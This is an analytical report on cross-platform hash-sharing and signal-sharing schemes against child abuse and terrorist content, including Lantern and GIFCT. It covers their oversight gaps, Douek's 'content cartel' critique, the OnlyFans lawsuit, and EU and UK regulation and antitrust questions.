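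The Tech Coalition's *Announcing Lantern* promised oversight through vetting, legal agreements and "data audits". The 2024 annual check consisted of staff training, a legal compliance survey and an assessment of how each company protects the data. One of the 26 participants failed it and had to leave. In 2025, 30 of 31 passed, and the other had joined too late in the year to take part.

These checks rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. BSR recommended exploring outside audits and access for trusted researchers. The Tech Coalition replied that it would consider whether privacy law allowed either. BSR has since reviewed financial companies' use of Lantern and the sharing of AI-related signals. As the Tech Coalition describes them, these reviews looked for human rights risks and did not test a sample of signals for accuracy.

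### From a police request to 18 payment accounts

A case in the Tech Coalition's 2025 report shows how Lantern can connect records from different industries:

1. Police asked Meta for information about a man suspected of producing and distributing abuse material.
2. Meta investigated and found attempts to arrange meetings with children in exchange for money, goods or services. The people involved seemed to include a mother and a babysitter.
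3. Meta reported the case to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports, and shared signals and background through Lantern.
4. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used the signals to find 18 accounts linked to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. It closed the accounts, banned the users and reported them.
5. Microsoft found several connected Xbox accounts and took action against them.
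6. Police later confirmed that Meta's information had contributed to an investigation that led to multiple arrests.

No hash could have led Block to those accounts, because a payment contains no image. The Tech Coalition says the transactions would have been hard to recognise as related to abuse without Meta's explanation. But the case began with a police request, and the police credited Meta's information in general, which they also received through other channels. Lantern's clearest contribution is therefore the discovery of the Cash App and Xbox accounts.

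### What 350,000 enforcement actions can show

The Tech Coalition credits Lantern with more than 350,000 enforcement actions since launch, including 76,928 in 2025. The larger figure is easy to mistake for an annual one because the coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*, a short web summary, introduces it in a sentence about 2025.

| Actions | To end of 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
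| Accounts | 30,989 | 102,082 | 31,504 | 164,575 |
| Web addresses | 389 | 135,077 | 27,646 | 163,112 |
| Pieces of content | 1,293 | 7,048 | 17,778 | 26,119 |
| Total | 32,671 | 244,207 | 76,928 | 353,806 |

Actions fell by more than two thirds in 2025, although companies shared over three times as many signals and the number of companies reporting results rose from 10 to 26. Part of the fall may come from a change in what companies counted. In 2024, half the actions were blocks that stopped users from sharing a link. Without those blocks, the 2024 total would still be 121,163, well above the 2025 total.

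The drop in account signals may explain part of the drop in account actions. New participants may also have worked through a backlog in 2024, as one company did when it compared old signals with its own records. The Tech Coalition attributes changes between years to how companies process signals and track results. It also notes that some signals arrive after the recipient has dealt with the offender, and that offenders have learned to avoid detection.

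The Tech Coalition calls its figures the minimum confirmed impact, because reporting is voluntary and the count leaves out action by the company that first shared the signal. The figures are a minimum for the number of actions, but not necessarily for Lantern's effect, because recipients might have found some of these accounts on their own. In one Brazilian case, signals from Meta led Roblox and Discord to new accounts but also matched accounts they had already removed.

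The total also counts very different actions equally. Closing the account of a man who is extorting dozens of children counts as one action, and so does deleting one photograph. Closing ten accounts that belong to the same offender counts as ten actions.

The Tech Coalition's 2025 report does not include the number of unsubstantiated signals or wrongly removed accounts, although BSR recommended publishing both. If 1 per cent of the account actions that year were wrong, about 315 accounts would have been affected, but the real rate could be much lower or higher.

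### Lists that specialists or victims control

Participants in Lantern judge the material on their own services. For the main child abuse hash lists, specialist organisations that can examine the files judge the material instead. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a nonprofit whose analysts assess and grade suspected abuse material, added 317,101 images and videos to its list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. It assessed 451,210 reports that year and confirmed that 311,610 of them (69 per cent) contained or led to abuse material.

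National hotlines have a similar confirmation rate. INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025* covers 57 hotlines in 52 countries, which exchanged 4.78 million suspected records and confirmed about two thirds as illegal. Some of the rest may have been harmful but legal in the country concerned, since national laws define abuse material differently. Both figures describe suspicions before the check, so they don't measure errors in the finished lists, but they suggest how many doubtful items a list might collect without checks.

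The IWF sends companies hashes, not the images. When an upload matches, the company can block it and report it to the authorities. The IWF and the hotlines also ask hosts to take down the original, but removal can be slow. INHOPE's members notified the host within a day for 76 per cent of addresses, but only 10 per cent of the material came down within a day and 69 per cent took more than a week. INHOPE cautions that staff log these times by hand and that the real response may be faster.

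NCMEC keeps a list of material that its own staff have reviewed and also hosts lists to which companies contribute directly. Companies use different algorithms to hash video, and nobody can convert one type of hash into another without the video itself. NCMEC has the original files, so its joint project with Meta, Google and Thorn can hash the videos again in the formats that companies use. The project processed 435,000 videos in 2025 and more than 784,000 in total, according to the Tech Coalition. GIFCT does not have the original files, so it would have to ask each contributing company to do this work.

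StopNCII, a service run by the British charity SWGfL, lets adults who fear that someone will share an intimate image of them hash it on their own phone or computer. Only the hash leaves the device, and participating companies use it to look for copies. No analyst sees the image before the hash is shared, which protects the victim's privacy but also means that someone could submit a harmless picture to get it removed, so a company that finds a match has to check whether the image breaks its rules.

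Tech Against Terrorism's alerts are simpler. Its staff find terrorist material, verify it and send the platform a link to the exact post, and the platform decides whether to remove it. This suits a small site, which needs only someone to read the message and open the link. But an alert covers only the copy that staff found. The organisation's hash list can help with other copies. It classifies the material on that list using both manual review and machine learning.

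### GIFCT's work on audio, links and user journeys

GIFCT is now also looking beyond file hashes. Its *Year Six Working Groups* describes a Signals Community of Practice for 2026, in which technical staff from member companies and applicants discuss real examples of terrorist activity. Outside experts can attend some sessions. The group has three topics, each addressing a weakness that earlier attacks exposed.

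The first is audio, which helped Facebook find altered copies of the Christchurch video and could also help with speeches and songs that have no picture. The second is how to share web addresses. Sharing them would have been useful after the Buffalo attack, when Facebook users mostly posted links. The database already accepts hashes of web addresses, but someone can evade an exact match by shortening the link or adding a few characters to the end.

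The third topic is the path a user takes between services, for example from a public video to a private chat group and then to a file host. This topic is the closest to Lantern's sharing of account signals, and it raises the same privacy questions. GIFCT says the group will work within legal and ethical safeguards. So far it has announced only a forum for discussion, not a way for members to exchange account signals.

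The table compares the main types of signal. Cyberattack indicators, such as the address of a malicious server, have some of the same properties as web addresses and accounts.

| Signal | Stability | Personal data | Check before action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash of a file | Any edit changes it | None about the uploader | Whether the post is a legitimate use, such as news |
| Perceptual hash of a file | Survives compression but often not cropping | Usually little, but may allow a blurred reconstruction | Whether the file is really the listed one, and why someone posted it |
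| Web address | Works until the page moves, and the content behind it can change | Sometimes a username within the address | What the link leads to now |
| Username | The owner can often change it quickly, and others may use the same one | Yes | Whether it is the same person and has broken this service's rules |
| Email address or payment identifier | Usually harder to replace than a username | Yes, and it may reveal a real identity | Whether the account's own activity supports the suspicion |
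| Keyword or AI prompt | Lasts until offenders adopt new terms | Little in itself, but searching for it can expose many users' messages | What the surrounding conversation means |
| Pattern of behaviour | Can persist when an offender opens a new account | Usually yes, through the accounts involved | Whether there is an innocent explanation |

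## The "content cartel" criticism and the replies to it

When a platform removes a post after a hash match, the person who posted it can see which platform acted, but nobody outside the consortium can see which company listed the file. This gap is central to the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's criticism of GIFCT and similar bodies in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020). She uses "content cartel" to mean platforms that work together to remove content or users "without adequate oversight". Her definition specifies inadequate oversight because she thinks some cooperation is useful and wants to keep it. She was writing in February 2020, when GIFCT was still becoming an independent organisation, so some of what she criticised has since changed.

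### Why cooperation is attractive and why it spreads

Douek starts with problems that competition between platforms cannot solve. If regulators broke up the largest companies, no single firm would control so much speech, but extremists could still move from one service to the next. When the messaging app Telegram purged some ISIS accounts, their users moved to another app, Riot. When Riot cracked down too, they moved to TamTam, a smaller app with little capacity to respond.

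Thorough moderation is also expensive. YouTube spent over $100 million on its technology for finding copyright violations, far more than a start-up could afford. If governments demand moderation that only rich companies can pay for, they protect those companies from new rivals, and shared tools reduce that protection by lowering the cost.

Hash-sharing consortia can also protect speech. Mariusz Żurawek, from Poland, was running the content-sharing site JustPaste.it alone when ISIS supporters began to use it. He struggled to moderate posts in Arabic, and one option was to remove them all. Joining GIFCT gave him a way to identify propaganda without doing that.

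Douek's next premise is that cooperation expands once it exists. Companies began with child abuse images. In 2016 they hesitated to extend the method to terrorism, because people disagree about what terrorism is, and one technology officer predicted that governments "would all come knocking". The companies announced the database by the end of that year, after European legislators threatened to pass laws if companies did not act voluntarily. By 2019 companies were also sharing information about foreign influence campaigns, and politicians and researchers were proposing similar schemes for disinformation, deepfakes and hate speech, often citing the existing ones as models.

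The legal scholar Danielle Citron had already used "censorship creep" to describe the spread of a tool from one kind of speech to another. Douek adds that joint action by companies spreads with the tool into categories that are harder to define. An image of child abuse is harmful in every context, but a deepfake may be a joke or a teaching aid.

GIFCT later extended its criteria to documents and web addresses, which supports part of this premise. But its database still covers only terrorism and violent extremism, while child safety and intimate images have separate schemes with their own rules. Because the method has spread across separate lists, people can judge each new use on its own, but critics have to raise the same objections each time.

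### How joint decisions hide who is responsible

Suppose platform A mistakenly adds a clip from a documentary to the shared list, and platform B removes a copy. Platform B can say that it relied on the list, GIFCT that it doesn't remove anything, and platform A that it never touched the post on platform B. All three statements are true, but no one takes responsibility to the film-maker for the whole decision.

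Douek thinks joint action also makes decisions look more reliable than they are. In 2019 Twitter, Facebook and Google removed accounts they linked to a Chinese campaign against protesters in Hong Kong. Facebook said it had acted on a tip from Twitter, and Google said its findings were consistent with what the other two had announced. Only Twitter released its data, so outsiders could see that it had removed some innocent accounts, and it took most of the criticism. A company that expects this treatment has good reason to publish less, so Douek doesn't rely on voluntary openness.

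Her other two concerns are about power and variety. Small platforms adopt large platforms' decisions because they lack the resources to check them. If many services remove the same material, the public may think that each decided independently, when one company decided and the rest followed.

### Where Douek would allow cooperation

Douek supports cooperation, with proper oversight, on content that is illegal and fairly easy to define, when small companies cannot build the tools themselves. Child abuse material is her clearest case, and she thinks footage of extreme violence such as the Christchurch video might also qualify. She wants each platform to make and defend its own rules on legal, contested content. For cases in between, she would look at how common the content is, how accurate the technology is, how much harm is at stake and whether the category includes political speech.

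Her examples of questions that companies should not settle jointly include "glorification of terrorism". This is a problem for GIFCT because about 70 per cent of its hashes carry the glorification label. GIFCT could reply that the label only describes an item, and that much of this material comes from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. That is a good answer for an official ISIS film, but a weaker one for a supporter's post if the label alone can justify an entry in the database.

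### A list that outsiders cannot inspect

Emma Llansó, a free-expression advocate then at the Center for Democracy & Technology, had criticised the database's lack of transparency and accountability before Douek's essay. Douek takes up the criticism, writing that only members know what the database contains or who added an item, and that no independent body can audit the entries. After Christchurch, members announced that they had added more than 800 hashes. Outsiders could not tell whether any were hashes of news reports that showed parts of the footage, or what share of the circulating versions the hashes covered.

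Publishing the list would let anyone keep editing a propaganda film until its hash no longer matched, and publishing the films themselves would spread them further. Even the Global Network Initiative, which brings companies and civil society groups together on free expression and privacy, suggests that operators prevent bulk downloads. These are arguments against open publication, but they don't rule out a confidential inspection by someone the companies did not choose.

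GIFCT publishes more than it used to. Its first transparency report, in 2019, was about 1,500 words long, and its main figure was the number of hashes. Douek objected that this measure rewards companies for adding hashes, accurate or not. GIFCT now also reports distinct items, labels and feedback, but it still doesn't publish an error rate. The Global Network Initiative wants such reports to explain how operators handle errors and when they accept or reject government requests.

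### No notice and no central appeal

The Global Network Initiative says that people who lose a post or an account to such a system "may receive no explanation or recourse". GIFCT cannot notify them because a hash contains nothing about the person who posted the file, so only the platform that removed the post knows whom to tell. GIFCT requires its members to offer appeals, but its six membership criteria do not require them to tell users that a shared hash contributed to the decision.

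An appeal can correct the shared list, but only if several companies choose to help:

1. The user appeals to platform B, which restores the post.
2. Platform B records in the database that it disagrees with the entry.
3. Platform A sees the feedback, reconsiders and removes the hash.
4. Other members that removed copies notice the change and restore them.

GIFCT makes the second and third steps possible but does not describe them as duties. Only about 2 per cent of hashes have any feedback, so the process probably stops after the first step in most cases. Douek wants every successful challenge to be reported back to the network, so that a user doesn't have to win the same argument on each service. She also thinks a shared appeals process could help users of small platforms that would never build a good one themselves.

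A central appeals body would need to see the disputed post, so it would have to collect the files and user data that hash-sharing was meant to keep apart. A simpler remedy that avoids this could be for Platform B to automatically mark a hash as "restored on appeal" without sending any information about the user. Other members would then know to check their own matches.

### One company's mistake on many services

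In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation added the cover of *Virgin Killer*, an album by the rock band Scorpions, to its list of child abuse images. Douek describes how internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia entry, which also stopped most people in Britain from editing any Wikipedia page. This happened even though the category was comparatively well defined and a specialist organisation ran the list.

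GIFCT's usual reply to this objection is that its members review each match before they act. How well this protects against errors depends on how many the reviewers catch. Suppose 20 platforms each receive a copy of a wrongly listed film. If their reviewers catch nine mistakes in ten, two platforms would remove it, but if they trust the listing and catch only half, ten would. Small companies have the least time to check. Douek cites a case study of JustPaste.it, which found that joining GIFCT took a lot of work even though the site relied on classifications already in the database.

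Errors in web addresses shared as hashes would be harder to spot. In April 2019 a French police unit told the Internet Archive, a digital library, to remove more than 500 addresses as terrorist propaganda. The list included a page of public-domain books from Project Gutenberg and a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings. The Archive's staff could read the addresses in the notice, but a company that receives only the hash of an address cannot tell what the address is until one of its users posts a matching link.

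Platforms would still make moderation errors without a shared list, however. Żurawek's fallback was to remove a whole language from his site. One participant in a Global Network Initiative discussion thought that not using hashes probably carried larger human rights risks than using them, especially for protecting children and preventing violence. This is an unnamed person's judgement, unsupported by figures, but critics do need to compare the list's errors with those that small platforms would make alone.

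### The focus on Islamist content

In 2022 almost all the hashes with an ideology label were for Islamist material. GIFCT attributes this to its original reliance on the UN sanctions list. Douek describes the same effect on individual companies. Facebook and Twitter removed Islamic State supporters more often than American white supremacists, because the US government kept no equivalent list of white supremacists.

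The imbalance does not by itself prove that Muslims suffer more mistaken removals, because ISIS produced a great deal of propaganda and an accurate list could reflect that. But the Global Network Initiative expects wrongful enforcement to fall more heavily on Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority languages. Checking whether this happens with GIFCT's database would require error rates by ideology and language, which GIFCT does not publish.

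GIFCT has reduced its dependence on the UN list by widening its criteria, but Douek warns about this kind of expansion. A list limited to groups that governments have designated reflects those governments' priorities, but dropping the limit gives companies more discretion over political speech.

Government priorities can also change quickly. Stabile (2025) notes in *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* that the United States designated several drug cartels as terrorist organisations in February 2025, while senior officials signalled that they would give less attention to white supremacist violence. GIFCT relies on a UN list, so a change in US designations does not automatically change its criteria, but it may change what GIFCT's American members look for.

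### Lost evidence of war crimes

The Syrian Archive, a civil society group, collects videos that document human rights abuses in Syria. Douek reports that YouTube had deleted more than a hundred thousand of the group's videos by 2020. She doesn't attribute these deletions to GIFCT, so they are evidence of how platforms treat such footage, not of how the shared database affects it.

The database could make the loss worse. If a member adds the hash of a film of an execution, other members can find and delete copies that investigators might have used, and the hash cannot replace them.

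Brian Fishman, then head of counterterrorism at Facebook, acknowledged that academics, activists and journalists may have legitimate reasons to share terrorist content. A reviewer can use context to spare a journalist's post, but this doesn't protect a video that a witness uploaded without explanation. To preserve such videos as evidence, a platform would have to store removed files securely for investigators, which conflicts with the privacy rules that lead companies to delete them.

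### Large companies and shared rules

Small members can ignore a listing or search only for hashes with certain labels. Douek doubts that this gives them much choice, because they lack the staff to use these options. In her view, large platforms that decide what glorifies terrorism are in effect deciding for everyone else in the forum. She wants smaller companies to share in those decisions and to be able to adjust the tools to their own needs, as clients of the web services company Cloudflare can with its child-safety scanner.

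The dependence also creates a practical risk. Stabile points out that several founders have cut their safety teams, and that the database will become less useful if these companies contribute fewer hashes. YouTube was the only company that reported how many hashes it added, so outsiders would have trouble noticing a decline.

In *Safe Havens for Hate*, which Stabile reviews, Columbia University professor Tamar Mitts considers what happens when platforms adopt similar rules. She examined the online behaviour of more than 100 hate groups and militant organisations and found that they look for services where they can reach a large audience without being suspended. Twitter users who moved to the less regulated site Gab after a suspension became more likely to post hateful content and to engage with the Oath Keepers, an American militia.

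These findings seem to favour common rules, since extremists gain little by moving if every service removes the same things. But Mitts warns that such convergence can "give too much power over online speech to a small number of actors". Common rules also leave someone whom the large platforms have misjudged with nowhere else to go. The harm is small for footage of an execution and much larger for political speech near the boundary of what the rules allow.

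Hash-sharing can lead platforms with different written rules to make more similar decisions, if reviewers defer to the company that listed a file. GIFCT could test this by asking members to judge a sample of matched files without seeing the labels or knowing that another company had listed them. If far fewer reviewers then chose to remove the files, much of the apparent agreement would be due to deference.

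Stabile thinks that Mitts, who focuses on text posts, may undervalue cooperation against livestreams and manifestos. Stabile also mentions a counterexample to Mitts's account of migration. In late 2022 TamTam removed more than a dozen channels belonging to the Terrorgram Collective, a white supremacist network that had been moving there from Telegram. TamTam was not a GIFCT member, so platforms sometimes act against the same groups without a consortium.

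### Informal government influence

Cindy Cohn, executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she "wouldn't want a central location where censorship decisions get made". She was concerned that a government could affect speech on many services by pressuring one organisation. GIFCT reported no formal government requests for its data in 2022, but that figure excludes informal pressure, such as the European threats that preceded the database.

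A government can also influence the hash list without contacting GIFCT. According to Douek, Facebook removes organisations that the US government designates as terrorist, even when they are part of another state. A company that follows one government's designations in its own moderation will find more material from that government's enemies, and some of it may also meet GIFCT's criteria.

In early 2025 Elon Musk was running X, one of GIFCT's founding companies, while also serving as a special government employee and close adviser to the US president. Stabile asks whether anyone could separate the views of X's leadership from those of a senior official. X has since left GIFCT, so the question is no longer pressing for the consortium, but GIFCT's voluntary structure did not prevent the leader of a member company from also working for the government.

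Cooperation might sometimes help companies resist governments. Douek suggests that a small platform under pressure to delete something could refuse by pointing to an established procedure. She adds that this is hard to assess because governments usually apply the pressure in private. A public record of governments' contacts with GIFCT and its members about particular content would make it easier to assess.

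### The OnlyFans lawsuit

In February 2022 three adult performers sued Meta and the owner of OnlyFans, a subscription site popular with sex workers, in a federal court in California. They alleged that OnlyFans had bribed Meta employees to put performers who used rival sites on Meta's internal list of dangerous organisations and individuals, and that Meta had spread the false designation to other platforms through GIFCT's database. FanCentro, one of the rivals, brought a similar suit, according to Engadget. Meta said it had found no evidence that anyone had abused the database, and OnlyFans said it knew of nothing to support the claims.

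Poritz (2022) reported in *Meta Fails to Shake Performers' OnlyFans 'Bribery' Lawsuit* that Judge William Alsup had refused to dismiss the case against Meta. The performers had submitted what looked like records of bank transfers to three Meta executives. According to Meta's (2024) request for judgment without a trial, the executives denied the payments under oath, the banks produced nothing to confirm them, and the performers withdrew the bribery allegation in July 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Wins Dismissal in Instagram Traffic Conspiracy Case* (2023) reports that Alsup soon afterwards dismissed the British company that owns OnlyFans from the case because his court had no jurisdiction over it.

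Meta also said that an employee had searched the internal list for the three performers and for 50 others chosen at random from a list of performers who had complained, and found none of them. TikTok had also restricted the plaintiffs' posts or accounts, although it did not use GIFCT's database at the time. This suggests a simpler explanation, that the posts broke several platforms' rules on sexual content. This is one side's account, but the performers took no depositions from Meta's staff about the alleged misuse of the terrorism tools.

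Meta offered to hash the performers' images and compare them with the shared database. The performers' lawyers had earlier asked the court for this comparison, but it never took place because the performers did not supply the images. In March 2024 the performers asked the court to dismiss their own case for lack of jurisdiction. Alsup (2024) refused in *Dangaard v. Instagram, LLC*, writing that so much time and effort had gone into the case that he would decide it on the merits.

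Alsup ruled for Meta on 23 September 2024. *Class Action Alleges Meta, OnlyFans 'Blacklisted' Certain Adult Performers* quotes his order as saying the performers had "failed to find any proof" that Meta had falsely classified them as terrorists. He wrote that he had "no choice", despite Meta's "questionable recordkeeping". According to Law360's *Dangaard et al v. Instagram, LLC et al*, Meta treated its internal list as a "living document" and kept no archive of past versions, which Alsup had criticised earlier in the case. Meta could therefore show who was on the list on the days it looked, but for earlier years it had to search for documents proposing additions.

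The lawsuit is not evidence that anyone misused GIFCT's database, but it does not establish that the database is safe from misuse either, because nobody compared the images with it. The poor records were Meta's, but a shared list also needs good records. A dated log of every addition and removal would let an auditor investigate a claim of misuse without relying on either side.

Meta's offer also suggests a practical remedy, which is to check a single user's file against the database without showing the user any other entry. If anyone could request a check, evaders could use the service to test whether edited copies still matched, but a platform could limit checks to posts it had already removed and whose users had appealed.

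### What GIFCT has changed

BSR published its human rights assessment of GIFCT in July 2021. In its later account of progress, GIFCT (2022) lists a new human rights policy and the use of human rights questions in its working groups among the year's notable achievements. These are changes to policy and procedure, and outsiders would have learned more about the database's effects from the measures of its use that BSR recommended and GIFCT postponed.

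GIFCT also set up an Independent Advisory Committee. Before the latest changes, GIFCT's governance page listed ten civil society members, six governments and two intergovernmental bodies. The governments had to belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states committed to internet freedom, and the chair could not represent a government. The committee's tasks included an annual report recommending priorities and assessing progress (GIFCT, 2025).

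This gave outsiders a regular way to criticise the organisation, but the governance page describes no power to inspect entries or demand records. The committee advised the Operating Board, which also reviewed and updated the committee's membership. Jonathan Russell, whom GIFCT announced as chair in October 2025, had previously worked on terrorism prevention at Meta. His experience was relevant, but his appointment did little to make the committee more independent of the companies.

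In November 2026 GIFCT announced an Independent Advisory Council to replace the committee, describing the new model as "more flexible, integrated, and expertise-driven". Flexibility could help it bring in a specialist on a particular language or conflict. But for Douek's purposes, the council's right to see information matters more than its range of expertise.

The Operating Board has changed more clearly. A third elected seat would give elected companies as many seats as the three remaining founders. But the first two elected members, Discord and the Amazon-owned Twitch, are not much like a small file host with a few moderators. The table compares Douek's main demands with GIFCT's position in late 2026.

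| Demand | What GIFCT has done | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the founding companies | Became a separate nonprofit, but three founders keep standing board seats | Partly |
| Outside overseers who can demand information | Created advisory bodies, with no published power to inspect entries | No |
| Independent audits | Commissioned outside reviews, but no published check of a random sample of entries | Partly |
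| Figures that reward accuracy | Publishes labels and feedback, but no error rate | Partly |
| Appeals that correct the shared list | Lets members record disagreement, with no published duty to pass on successful appeals | Mostly not |
| A say for smaller companies | Added elected board seats, so far held by large services | Partly |
| Limits on expansion | Publishes criteria and consulted before extending them, but glorification is still the largest category | Partly |

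An audit could be small. If an independent reviewer checked 1,000 randomly chosen items and found 50 that did not belong, the error rate for the whole database would be about 5 per cent, with a margin of roughly 1.4 percentage points either way. The main obstacle is that companies have deleted many of the original files. GIFCT could avoid this problem for new entries by drawing the sample soon after members add them, while the members still have the files.

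## Laws that require sharing and laws that restrain it

Platform B, the small file host, joined GIFCT by choice and can ignore any entry in the database. If a regulator then tells file hosts to match uploads against known terrorist material, platform B will need someone else's list, because it has removed too little to build its own. Few such lists exist. GIFCT's is open only to members, and Tech Against Terrorism keeps another. If platform B leaves the consortium, it must find a replacement or explain to the regulator why it doesn't need one. It also risks a fine if it keeps a film on the list that turns out to be illegal, while deleting a film by mistake will rarely have consequences for it.

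In this way, a voluntary list can become effectively compulsory even if no law names it. The companies' private criteria then carry legal weight, although they were not written to match any country's definition of illegal content. The European Union has stopped short of requiring matching for terrorist content, while the United Kingdom is close to expecting it.

### One hour to remove, but no duty to match

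The EU's regulation on terrorist content online, Regulation 2021/784, has applied since 7 June 2022. It covers hosting services of any size that make users' content available to the public in the EU, wherever the company is based. An authority in any member state can order a service to remove a particular item within one hour of receiving the order. If the company has never received an order before, the authority must explain the procedure at least 12 hours before issuing one, except in an emergency. A company that persistently fails to comply can be fined up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

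A removal order concerns content that an authority has already located, so a company doesn't need a hash database to obey it, mainly just someone on duty to read it. The European Commission counted at least 349 orders by the end of 2023, or about 18 a month. Tech Against Terrorism's small team found 10,000 pieces of propaganda in 30 days, so formal orders could only have dealt with a tiny part of the problem.

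The regulation's rules on "specific measures" come closer to requiring hash matching. If a national authority finds that a service is exposed to terrorist content, for example because it has received two or more final removal orders in a year, the service must act against the spread of such content and report on what it has done. Ireland's media regulator made such findings about TikTok, X and Meta's Instagram in November 2024. The company chooses the measures, which might include adding moderators, improving reporting tools or matching hashes. The regulation expressly rules out any obligation to monitor everything users post or to use automated tools. But a company that must show results to its regulator may find hash matching the easiest measure to document.

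The regulation includes several safeguards for problems that GIFCT leaves to its members. It excludes material published for journalism, education, art or research. If a company uses automated tools as a specific measure, it must have people oversee them and verify their decisions. Companies must generally tell users about removals and answer their complaints within two weeks. The authority in a company's home country can review an order from another member state and cancel its effect.

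Companies must keep the removed content for six months, in case a court reverses the removal or investigators of terrorist offences need it. This would give an auditor of a shared list time to examine the original files, if the law allowed that use. It is less useful to a group documenting war crimes, because the group has no right to the stored files.

Notices from outside bodies can also gain legal weight. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms to give priority to reports from approved "trusted flaggers". The Global Network Initiative gives the example of the Central Bank of Ireland, which can report fraudulent financial services. The platform still decides what to do about each report.

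### Britain's recommendations

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures against it. Ofcom describes suitable measures in codes of practice, the first of which came into force in March 2025. A company doesn't have to follow a code, but one that does counts as complying with the duties the code covers. A company that uses other measures must be able to show that they satisfy the Act. If they don't, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Following the codes is therefore much safer for a small company without lawyers.

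In June 2025, Ofcom's *Pushing platforms to go further* proposed adding hash matching for terrorist content and for intimate images shared without consent, along with plans for handling a surge of illegal content in a crisis. Ofcom then split up the proposals and decided on them at different times.

| Rule | Who it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU removal orders and specific measures | Services hosting public content in the EU, of any size | In force since 7 June 2022 |
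| First UK illegal-content codes | User-to-user and search services with links to the UK | In force since March 2025 |
| UK hash matching for intimate images | Varies with type, size and risk; includes small services at high risk | Decided 18 May 2026; Ofcom expected it to start in autumn 2026 |
| UK crisis protocols | User-to-user services the code specifies; police channel for large platforms | Decided 9 June 2026; laid before Parliament 18 June |
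| UK hash matching for terrorist content | As proposed in 2025, large services at medium or high risk and file-sharing services of any size at high risk | Laid before Parliament 16 November 2026; expected to start in February 2027 |

The terrorism measure is not yet in force. Ian Murray, the minister for online safety, told Parliament that either House could object within 40 days and that the changes would take effect 21 days after Ofcom issued them (*Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026). *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) gives February 2027 as the likely start. As proposed, the measure would apply to a high-risk file host however few users it had, according to *Ofcom File Scanning* (2025), a briefing on the consultation by Open Rights Group, a digital rights group.

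Murray's statement describes hash matching for terrorist content as something Ofcom recommends. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), his department's press release of the same day, states more firmly that the technology "will also have to be used". This misdescribes how the codes work, but many companies will probably read the recommendation as a requirement. The release also presents removal "without anyone having to see it first" as an advantage, whereas GIFCT relies on human review to catch false matches and legitimate uses.

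For intimate images, Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) comes close to naming a list by calling for a database equivalent to or better than StopNCII. A speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 1st June 2026* (2026) calls this "a clear legal expectation", while allowing "demonstrably equivalent tools". Open Rights Group objects that nobody verifies the images behind the database, which leaves it open to abuse. Ofcom's draft *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user to user services* distinguishes verified hashes, made from content that someone had determined to be abusive before upload, from unverified ones. The distinction is useful only if platforms check matches to unverified hashes more carefully.

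Ofcom is already enforcing the Act's general duties in this area. Its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* focuses on hash matching for intimate images and includes investigations into the providers of two adult services. Because those cases rest on the Act itself, Ofcom can question a company about hash matching even if a particular recommendation has not taken effect.

Ofcom's crisis measures overlap with GIFCT's emergency procedure. Greenberg's *Ofcom Pushes Tech Firms to Stop Illegal Content Going Viral* reports that Ofcom expects platforms to set up a temporary response team as soon as possible after a crisis begins, and afterwards to write an analysis that it can demand to see. Large platforms should also have a dedicated channel for police to reach them. The analyses could fill gaps in GIFCT's notices, although Ofcom has not promised to publish them. Responding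 quickly can lead to mistakes, and the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, notes that Ofcom recognised that moderation errors could increase in a crisis. Ofcom still judged the measures proportionate, although in its Buffalo report it had doubted how much the industry's response affected the spread of footage.

Ofcom can also issue a compulsory Technology Notice requiring a particular service to deal with terrorist or child-abuse content, when it considers this necessary and proportionate (Ofcom, 2026). It has to justify each notice for the company concerned, whereas a code applies to many companies at once. A code's scope may also keep growing, as Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on extending proactive technology to more kinds of harm.

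### Competitors that agree on what to remove

GIFCT's members compete for users and advertising. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU treaty has a similar rule. Both concern agreements and coordination, so a platform that removes a film for breaking the platform's rules has made an ordinary business decision. But if all the members promise each other to remove whatever is on the list, someone whose business depends on the removed material may argue that their agreement is a boycott.

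The best-known recent test involves the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), a World Federation of Advertisers initiative that set common standards for the kinds of content advertisers might want to avoid. In August 2024, X sued the federation and several large advertisers in a federal court in Texas, alleging that they had used GARM to organise a boycott after Elon Musk bought the company, costing it billions of dollars. The obvious defence is that each advertiser had its own reasons not to appear beside offensive posts. X would need to show that there was an agreement and that it harmed competition, not just that X lost customers.

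The federation closed GARM within days of the lawsuit, before any court had ruled on it, and said the allegations had drained its limited resources. The same could happen to GIFCT, because a small nonprofit may not survive long enough to win a case, even with a good defence.

US agencies have taken up the same theory. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, asked the public for evidence of "tech censorship", including any evidence that companies had coordinated it. That June it allowed the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic to merge on condition that the merged company would not coordinate with others to steer advertising away from publishers over their political views. Individual advertisers could still choose where their advertisements appeared. In July the Justice Department told a court that competition law can protect competition between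 viewpoints. The case concerned the Trusted News Initiative, in which news organisations and platforms cooperated against misinformation.

Courts have also restrained the agencies. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked the FTC's demand for documents from Media Matters, a group that had criticised X over advertisements beside extremist posts. The judge found that the demand was probably retaliation for protected speech. None of these disputes concerned hashes of terrorist videos. A narrow list of execution footage is much easier to defend than a standard for acceptable political speech, because it serves an obvious safety purpose and doesn't shut any competitor out of a legitimate market. But the glorification label extends to political speech, where an opponent could more plausibly allege that companies had jointly suppressed a viewpoint.

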